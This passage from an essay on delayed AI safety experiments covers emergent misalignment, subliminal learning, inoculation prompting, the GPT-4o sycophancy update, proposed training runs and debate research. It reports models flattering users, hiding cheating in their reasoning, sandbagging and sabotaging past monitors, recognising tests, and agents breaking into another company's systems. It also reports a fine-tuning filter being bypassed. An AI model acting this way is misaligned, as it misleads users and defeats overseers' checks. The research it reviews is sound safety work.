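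Later work made the experiment even cheaper. In June 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers up to 9 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning a model of that size on two million tokens costs a few cents by the Olmo arithmetic. But this Llama model came out in September 2024, so the result is better evidence of how cheap the experiment is than of how early anyone could have run it.

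A commenter doubted that this was the same effect, because medical advice is much closer to the test questions than code is. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting murder is still a large jump.

An earlier attempt could also have missed the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the results from tiny models, though different training data or a stricter standard might explain it. The models also learned their task before they became misaligned, so a researcher who stopped training once they had learned it would usually have seen no misalignment. One reader of *Open problems in emergent misalignment* fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the insecure code, asked each question five times and found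 no misaligned answers.

### Passing on a love of owls through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, including Betley and Evans, reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning:

1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction to love owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random-looking numbers.
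3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of these sequences.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls about 60 per cent of the time. The preference generally transferred only if teacher and student came from the same original model. One of Meta's Llama models did not pick up the preference from an OpenAI model's numbers, so the numbers probably contained no hidden message about owls that any model could read.

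A short calculation makes the result less strange. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount d. On a given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student's parameters by a multiple of JᵀJd. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

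dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The calculation doesn't show how much of a particular preference the student will pick up.

That depends heavily on the details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models. LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning in the sparse autoencoder comparison, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

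W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits its complexity. A model that normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers mentioned them in 50.4 per cent after fine-tuning at rank 32, but in only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. Fine-tuning all the weights removed the effect. In many cases, so did changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) between training and testing.

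Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be true of these language models, but Evans says the effect also appears in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, which don't need LoRA for training.

The language-model version was possible from August 2023 at the earliest, so the delay was at most 23 months. The small-network version could have come much sooner. Its delay was ten years if counted from 2015, which is a fairer start than fifty years ago, when Evans says people studied networks of this kind. By 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had popularised distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs, so researchers had a reason to ask what else the second network picks up. A researcher in 2015 would have understood the result, but probably not its importance for safety, since few developers were then trying to filter bad behaviour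 out of text written by AI.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Inoculation prompting is a way to keep a model from picking up a bad habit in its training data. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the habit, then leaves out the instruction when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they added the instruction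 only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

They then returned to insecure code and told the model in every example that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated emergent misalignment on the usual questions, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code made little difference.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The usual training formula fits this idea. If the model already gives the next token a probability p, the push to raise that token's score is proportional to

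1 − p

Suppose an instruction to write Spanish raises p, the probability the model gives a Spanish word, from 0.01 to 0.9. Training's push toward that word, 1 − p, then falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found something similar in practice in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper from the same month. The instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training were also the best at preventing the model from learning it.

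Inoculation partly hides the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could still give misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. In Tan and colleagues' own tests, even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

Anyone with access to GPT-3.5 Turbo could have tried the Spanish test from August 2023, 26 months before these papers appeared. Tan and colleagues repeated it on an open model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuning a model of that size on ten million tokens costs less than a dollar. Parts of the idea were already around. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had improved models' behaviour by adding descriptive labels to pretraining text. The comparison model from February 2025, trained on conversations in which users asked for insecure code, was also a kind of inoculation, as Tan and colleagues point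 out. Counting from that result, the delay was eight months. Two teams reached the idea at about the same time, which suggests that it had become fairly easy to think of.

### Why did nobody look?

The best-supported explanation for why researchers found emergent misalignment only by chance is that they were testing for something else. Betley and colleagues note that earlier work on the safety of fine-tuning had mostly tested whether it makes a model comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model usually refuses such requests, so it would have looked fairly safe. Sztyber-Betley's napalm question was a test of this kind, and the couple would have found nothing if they had stopped there.

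Theory gave researchers no reason to look further. Bacteriologists firmly believed that bacteria only divide, but few people seem to have had a definite view about how training on insecure code would affect a model's opinions. Most probably assumed, without much thought, that a model learns roughly what its examples show. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, admit that researchers do not understand language models well enough to know what fine-tuning will do.

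Since then, researchers have developed the idea that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning can change which one the assistant resembles. This idea has already suggested new experiments. Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a taste for Wagner, that together fit Adolf Hitler. The model then said its name was Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the fine-tuning data. But the same group found by accident that fine-tuning a model on about 200 examples of nineteenth-century bird names could make it write as if it were living in that century.

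Researchers still can't reliably predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used the same insecure code to fine-tune copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. Training for a good trait doesn't reliably improve behaviour either. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) collects results in which training for warmth and empathy made models flatter users and make more errors, while training on certain other good traits improved their behaviour broadly.

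The lack of a theory is a weaker explanation for why nobody tested for subliminal learning earlier, because the calculation above uses only mathematics that researchers had known for decades. Nobody had thought to apply it to a trait that the training data never mentions.

It is harder to show that too few people were fine-tuning models out of curiosity, because nobody has counted them and many developers were fine-tuning models for practical purposes. Betley's story supports the idea a little, since he made the discovery with a low-priority experiment and a question he had no particular reason to ask. Lack of skill was not the problem, since OpenAI and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* both reported follow-up experiments within four months of the February 2025 paper.

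### Can people neglect an experiment they never imagined?

One could argue that nobody neglected these experiments, because nobody had thought of them. This is mostly true of the insecure-code experiment itself. Like cooling magnesium diboride in 1960, it was one of thousands of possible tests, and hardly anyone would have been interested in a null result.

But researchers could have thought of a more general check without such inspiration. After any fine-tuning, a developer can ask the model a fixed set of ordinary questions and compare its answers with the original model's. Asking eight questions a hundred times each costs a few dollars. Even if only one question had a 5 per cent chance of getting a misaligned answer, asking it a hundred times would give a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training,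 so they had reason to look for other side effects.

Such a check would still miss some problems. In one of Evans's examples, researchers fine-tuned a model on recipes that were poisonous if they contained seafood and normal otherwise. The model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A developer would have to ask about many subjects to find this behavior.

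Knowing about emergent misalignment has not been enough to prevent it. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" models to answer even harmful requests so that it can find out what its systems could do without safeguards. Evans said in mid-2026 that some of these models had recently turned out to be somewhat misaligned, and that the people using them had not known.

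## Why do AI companies leave unrun the tests that only they can run?

Few people outside Anthropic can use its helpful-only models, so it was left to its own staff to notice that some were misaligned. Other safety tests need a company's training process or its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot run them however much they spend. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a short list of training runs that he thinks AI companies should consider. In each, a company would alter its real training process and study the resulting model, presumably without releasing it.

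### Four unusual training runs

A fresh-start run would remove the influence of earlier AIs. New models are trained on a great deal of text that older models wrote and on people's descriptions of how those models behave, so a new model may partly be copying ChatGPT or Claude. The company would filter out all such text since 2020 and reduce its alignment training to one simple core method. If the model still behaved well, much of its good behaviour would be due to that method. If it behaved badly, current models probably get some of their good behaviour from earlier ones. One difficulty is that companies use existing models to help train new ones, so they might first have to build a weaker model from clean data to help instead.

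In a clean-reasoning run, a developer would train a model as usual but never reward or punish its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In OpenAI's experiments, models penalised too heavily for what they wrote in their reasoning learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Comparing a clean-reasoning model with a normal one would show how much ordinary training has already made the reasoning less revealing.

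In an all-signals run, by contrast, the company would train on every available sign of bad behaviour, including the chain of thought, safety evaluations, measurements of the network's internal activity and reports from real use. This would show how good a model can be made to look, and whether that model differs much from an ordinary one.

In a worst-case run, a company would make each training choice in whatever way seems most likely to cause dangerous misalignment, within the range of what a developer might plausibly do. It might drop alignment training and reward elaborate cheating, for example, but it would not directly teach the model to be misaligned. If the model stayed harmless, that would be strong reassurance about ordinary training. If it became dangerous, researchers could test their detection methods on a realistic example, but they would not know which choice was responsible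 because all of them changed at once.

Commenters objected mainly to the all-signals run. One reader insisted that developers always hold some tests back from training, because a good score on a test used in training may only mean that the model learned the test. Others replied that the model was for study, not use, and agreed that nobody could be sure how aligned it was. A reader thought that rewarding cheating might just repeat an earlier Anthropic study, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. Another asked what a worst-case run would cost, and wondered whether the staff time would rule out everything except toy models.

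### Small versions and accidental ones

No company appears to have published a full-scale version of any of the four tests. Greenblatt thought small versions of many of them could still be interesting, and some partial versions exist. For example, the study of self-fulfilling misalignment used a filtered model that was close to a fresh start, because its developers had removed most documents about AI from its training data.

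*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that a small experiment can test one part of the worst-case run. The researchers took 103 programming problems and made their tests incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran, and its instructions hinted at such tricks. Training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each. The researchers repeated every run four or five times and trained control models in a version where the tricks did not work. Some models were first trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but the documents did not prevent broader misalignment.

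A run like that can show that an effect exists, but the effect may be much weaker in a company's own models and in realistic tasks, as OpenAI found in its midtraining test.

The closest evidence on the clean-reasoning run comes from training mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought (CoT), in violation of its own policy. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less revealing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with this analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8 per cent of the training episodes of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating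 inadequate processes* counts this as at least the company's second such incident.

Accidents are a poor substitute for a planned experiment, which would include a matching model trained without the mistake. But they suggest that the clean-reasoning run would take fairly little extra work. Because OpenAI already aims not to grade the chain of thought, much of the work would be following that policy correctly.

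### An update that flattered its users

The best-documented gap in a company's testing involved a far cheaper test. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

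OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the update had passed. Staff ran standard question sets on subjects such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users, and experts chatted with the model. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, though its published guidelines for models included avoiding it.

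Part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

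0.3w − 0.1(1 − w) > 0

which is true once w is more than a quarter. Each change to the rewards can look harmless alone and still help to push the total past such a point.

OpenAI did have a warning about the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the updated version and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going, and staff set up a discussion channel about the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

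#### Would an existing test have caught it?

A researcher had described the risk in 2021. Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and outsiders had since used it on models from several companies. OpenAI's test was more than two years late if counted from 2022, or 11 months late if counted from May 2024, when GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT. OpenAI released five major updates to the model in those 11 months.

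Building a test was not much work either. Joseph Thacker and a friend published one on 30 April, five days after the update had reached everyone (Thacker 2025, *Introducing the Glazing Score*). A test made that quickly may be crude, but OpenAI had the staff to make a better one.

It is less certain that the older tests would have caught the problem. Anthropic's 2022 evaluation mostly checked whether a model's opinions shifted towards the user's, and a model could do well on that and still praise a bad business idea. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company should definitely have had such tests, but asked what they would have shown. Even an imperfect score might have helped, because the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers.

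### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a release. In the meantime it went back to a version from March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. But it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

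By August the company was publishing measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next main model, reports sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for GPT-4o, and 0.052 and 0.040 for the two main versions of GPT-5. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so the objection to the all-signals run applies here too. Early measurements on real conversations, which are somewhat better evidence, showed sycophancy falling by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones.

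In October 2025 OpenAI published new evaluations of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 per cent. Georgetown Law criticised the company for not describing in detail how it had identified troubling conversations, and for not committing to update the figures regularly.

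The commercial pressure remained. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Which causes have evidence behind them?

The evidence on the GPT-4o update favours commercial pressure and a lack of staff attention as explanations. OpenAI could see that more people came back each day to the flattering version. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of the launch process. The misuse team was looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for users in distress.

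Greenblatt's runs would also need a lot of computing power. Training one of the companies' best models probably costs far more than the few million dollars spent on gpt-oss. While chips are training an experimental model, they cannot serve customers or train the next product. But only the fresh-start run clearly requires new pretraining. For the other three, a company could probably start from a model it had already pretrained and repeat only the later stages. Those stages took up a small part of Olmo's training time, though companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning would save less.

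Companies do spend computing power on safety when a product depends on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools, at "significant compute cost". The company now requires alignment evaluations before its own staff can use such models widely. No product launch depends on a training run that yields only knowledge, so managers can always put it off.

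The speed of AI development makes this worse. The critical essay *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI set 10,000 copies of a newer model to work on a mathematics problem four days after its training began. If a comparison takes months, the company may replace the model being tested before the results arrive.

Legal risk could discourage testing or encourage it. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One was brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They used the GPT-5 system card to argue that the company's testing was inadequate. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise OpenAI to publish less, but skipping tests also carries legal risk, since the parents' complaint was that the company had tested too little. The idea that companies avoid tests because they fear the results is mostly inferred from who the results would harm,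 as it was for fingerprint examiners.

There is better evidence that testing can be dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI has since isolated such work more strictly and paused projects that did not meet the new rules. It had not tried to make those agents misaligned, and a deliberately misaligned model with similar skills could do more damage. That is a good reason to try the worst-case run on a weak model first, but it does not apply to a sycophancy test or a clean-reasoning run.

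### Bad news that companies published

AI companies have also published many findings that make them look bad. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released results from tests of each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

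Anthropic has searched its own users' conversations for sycophancy, which no outsider could have done. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The figure was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it also reported errors in its own training and monitoring. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural tests, the company's tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

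OpenAI likewise reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without the monitors detecting it.

Some favourable results are hard to interpret for the same reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra* argues that a sudden drop to zero is a bad sign, because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. In simulations of ordinary work, Astra wrote that it might be in a test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. It is hard to find out whether Astra recognised the hacking tests by questioning the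 finished model. Training a second model differently might show this, but only the developer can do that.

These disclosures are evidence that companies do not suppress every unwelcome result. They are weaker evidence about which tests companies choose to run, because outsiders cannot see results that companies kept private or tests they never started.

### What outsiders are allowed to test

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but some safety tests break its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research. Researchers who try to get around a model's safeguards, even to assess a threat to national security, risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

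The related proposal *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* asked companies to protect people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on matters such as privacy. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these testers, and under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company can stop a project by suspending accounts, without going to court. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic safety research after seeing a draft, but the proposal found gaps in protection at the leading companies. Some had special access programmes for researchers, but these could be slow to respond.

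Companies no longer have to write such a promise themselves. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, offers standard wording in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of use and agrees not to take legal action over that research. The promise covers only that company's systems, and only work that researchers report while the programme is active.

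Fine-tuning services have limits too. The team that discovered emergent misalignment got its insecure code past OpenAI's automatic check only after removing the most suspicious examples. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* warns that OpenAI could change its rules at any time and forbid the experiment. The team also didn't know exactly which training method OpenAI's service used.

Open models avoid these restrictions, but they may not behave the same way. One reader fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the insecure code and asked what it would do as ruler of the world. It proposed worldwide surveillance, censorship and starting wars. The reader then asked it the same question another thousand times and got no other answer as misaligned.

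## Are the delays real, or do they only look long in hindsight?

Hindsight makes some of the delays look considerably longer than they were. Historians measure a delay backwards from an experiment they know worked, which can make ordinary research look negligent. A test seems obvious once everyone knows the answer, and nobody writes the history of cheap tests that would have found nothing.

### Knowing how it ended

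Zuckerman and Lederberg knew that calling a discovery late could look like "Whig history", which tells the past as a story leading up to the present. They also knew that scientists misremember their own discoveries, so they checked Lederberg's memories against documents from the time. The documents help establish what happened, but they are less useful for judging whether someone could have done the work sooner.

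Psychologists call the general problem hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff reported an experiment in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to think their group's ending had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

The best protection against hindsight bias is a document written before the result. In 1950, Purcell and Ramsey argued for testing parity, and Hubinger published his maze plan 20 months before anyone reported a result like the one he wanted. But such documents can also be evidence that there was no real delay. The researchers Betley's team surveyed did not expect emergent misalignment, so it is hard to say they overlooked something obvious.

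The philosopher Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, made the deeper objection that scientists rarely abandon a major theory because of one experiment. In his view, they keep adjusting the theory, and they call an experiment crucial only after a rival theory has done better for a long time. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment showed that light is a wave, but other physicists agreed only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory further. If Lakatos is right, an experiment that looks decisive today might have settled nothing if someone had run it earlier.

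An example from Lakatos shows how easily hindsight can make a delay look avoidable. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists spent decades purifying samples to test this, and many of the weights they measured still weren't whole numbers. Atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving alike in chemical reactions, so chemical purification couldn't separate them. Lakatos complained that Prout's followers lacked the courage and imagination to try strong centrifuges. But they had little reason to build one before anyone had the idea of chemically identical atoms with different weights.

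His argument is strongest for experiments meant to choose between whole theories. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) points out that an experiment can favor one hypothesis over its rivals without settling the matter for good. Most late experiments tested something much narrower, such as whether examiners ever declare a false match or whether a saliency map changes when the network's weights do. People could say beforehand what each result would mean and needed no new theory to understand it. Physicists, for example, accepted Wu's result within weeks.

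### One strain in twenty

Lederberg was also lucky. Zuckerman and Lederberg report that with the techniques of 1946, only 5 per cent of *E. coli* strains would have shown any exchange of genes. Tatum's mutants happened to come from one of those strains.

If an earlier researcher had picked strains at random, the chance that n strains in a row all failed would have been

0.95ⁿ

Testing one strain would have given a 5 per cent chance of success, and testing ten about 40 per cent. A researcher would have needed 59 strains for a 95 per cent chance, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. Strains in a laboratory's collection are often related, which would raise the number needed. The researcher would also have had to make double mutants of each strain.

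An earlier attempt would therefore probably have failed, and a failure might have done harm. If a geneticist in 1935 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that *E. coli* exchanges genes, a negative result from one strain should have lowered this only to about 9.5 per cent, because 19 strains in 20 would fail even if the species does exchange genes. But the geneticist would not have known that, and might have reported that the question was closed, as Palmer did with stomach bacteria. Trying about sixty strains would have been a good test, because 59 failures would have lowered the chance to about half a per cent.

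If someone had tried one new strain every year from 1908, the chance of a success before 1946 would have been 86 per cent. If they had started in 1935, when geneticists would have understood the result, it would have been 43 per cent. So bad luck could explain the delay after 1935, but probably not the longer delay after 1908. Luck also doesn't explain why so few people tried.

### The tests nobody remembers

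The selection objection is more damaging. Suppose researchers could run 1,000 cheap tests, and ten would give striking results. Fifty years later, historians would know about those ten and wonder why they took so long. But nobody could have picked them out beforehand, so researchers would have had to run all 1,000 to find them. That would have been worthwhile only if one striking result was worth more than the cost of a hundred tests.

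This largely excuses the physicists who never cooled magnesium diboride and the researchers who did not fine-tune a model on insecure code. A thousand such fine-tuning runs at $32 each would cost $32,000, less than one full training run in Tice and colleagues' study of self-fulfilling misalignment. But if each run took half a day to prepare and check, one person would need about two years to do all thousand.

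The objection is much weaker when a test would have been worth running even without a surprising result. If fingerprint examiners had made no errors in a large test in 1930, courts would have had good evidence for a method they already relied on. If a trial had shown that steroids save lives after head injuries, doctors would have had a reason to keep using them.

A fair sample of late experiments would have to include the ones that nobody ran. One could build it like this:

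1. Collect every experiment that researchers proposed in some set of papers or public lists from a given year.
2. Ask experts who do not know the results to estimate each experiment's cost and say what they would learn from each possible outcome.
3. Record which experiments anyone ran in the next five years, and what they found.
4. Run a random selection of the rest.

The last step is expensive, but without it nobody can tell whether researchers were right to skip those experiments. If the skipped experiments turn out to be as informative for their cost as the ones they ran, researchers chose badly.

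Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety. The history of Hubinger's five proposals comes closest, but five are far too few. The mass reproduction of ICML 2026 papers is a larger sample, and its selection did not depend on surprising results. Nearly a quarter of the papers had false or disputed claims. If even half of those were real errors, cheap checks of published claims succeed far more often than one time in a hundred. This is weak evidence about experiments on new questions, where most ideas may well produce nothing useful.

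### Debate and the case for waiting

Sometimes researchers wait because the experiment would not work yet. The best example in AI safety is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

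In theory, a debate can settle questions that are much too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They repeat the process on that half, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. People's arguments are rarely this tidy, so the method needed experiments.

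The 2018 paper included only one such experiment. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was a small program that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent without a debate. Irving and colleagues left debates in ordinary language for later because dialogue systems were still far too poor.

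#### What people could test without AI

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed starting debate experiments right away, with people playing the debaters as well as the judge. This would at least show whether people are good enough judges.

A team at OpenAI tried this in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or claimed to have meant something else. The team changed the rules to force debaters to commit themselves, but a dishonest debater could still make an argument so large that the honest one knew it was wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Training Language Models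 to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Two more studies with human-written arguments, both by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), also found no benefit. In both, judges answered hard questions about a long text that they had not read or had no time to read properly. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* gave judges one argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments.

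The first clear success came from some of the same researchers at New York University. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters could show short, verified quotations from a story the judge had not read. Other judges instead talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with a debate and 74 per cent with the adviser.

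That comparison could have been run without a language model. Barnes and colleagues had even tried questions about a text from which the judge saw only limited quotes, but they preferred the physics puzzles, whose concepts were unfamiliar to judges. They had also given up comparing debate statistically with simpler methods, and wanted a form of debate in which judges were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The successful 2023 result would not have met that standard. Someone could probably have found the ten-point advantage in 2019 or 2020, so three or four years of this delay look avoidable.

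#### What had to wait for better models

For debates between language models, most of the wait was justified. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) reports that in the company's earlier attempts, models failed to engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds. Its experiment with Claude 2 avoided the problem by having each side write only an opening statement. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, while a judge that saw no arguments scored about 67. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 for the debaters, debate worked no better than a single adviser. They thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for debate to make a difference.

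Clearer results followed within months. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden story, and GPT-4 Turbo generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

However, the judges in that study did not have the story, so debate may have helped mostly by giving them quotations from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser's side was chosen at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

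*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, without hiding a text from them. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief. People became more accurate after reading a debate, but the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though chance could explain that fall.

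| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Language models | People | 41% | No improvement | 58% |

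*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also provides direct evidence that debate can fail with weaker models. It tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three most capable pairs, but made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a test on only one of the two less capable pairs would have found no benefit from debate.

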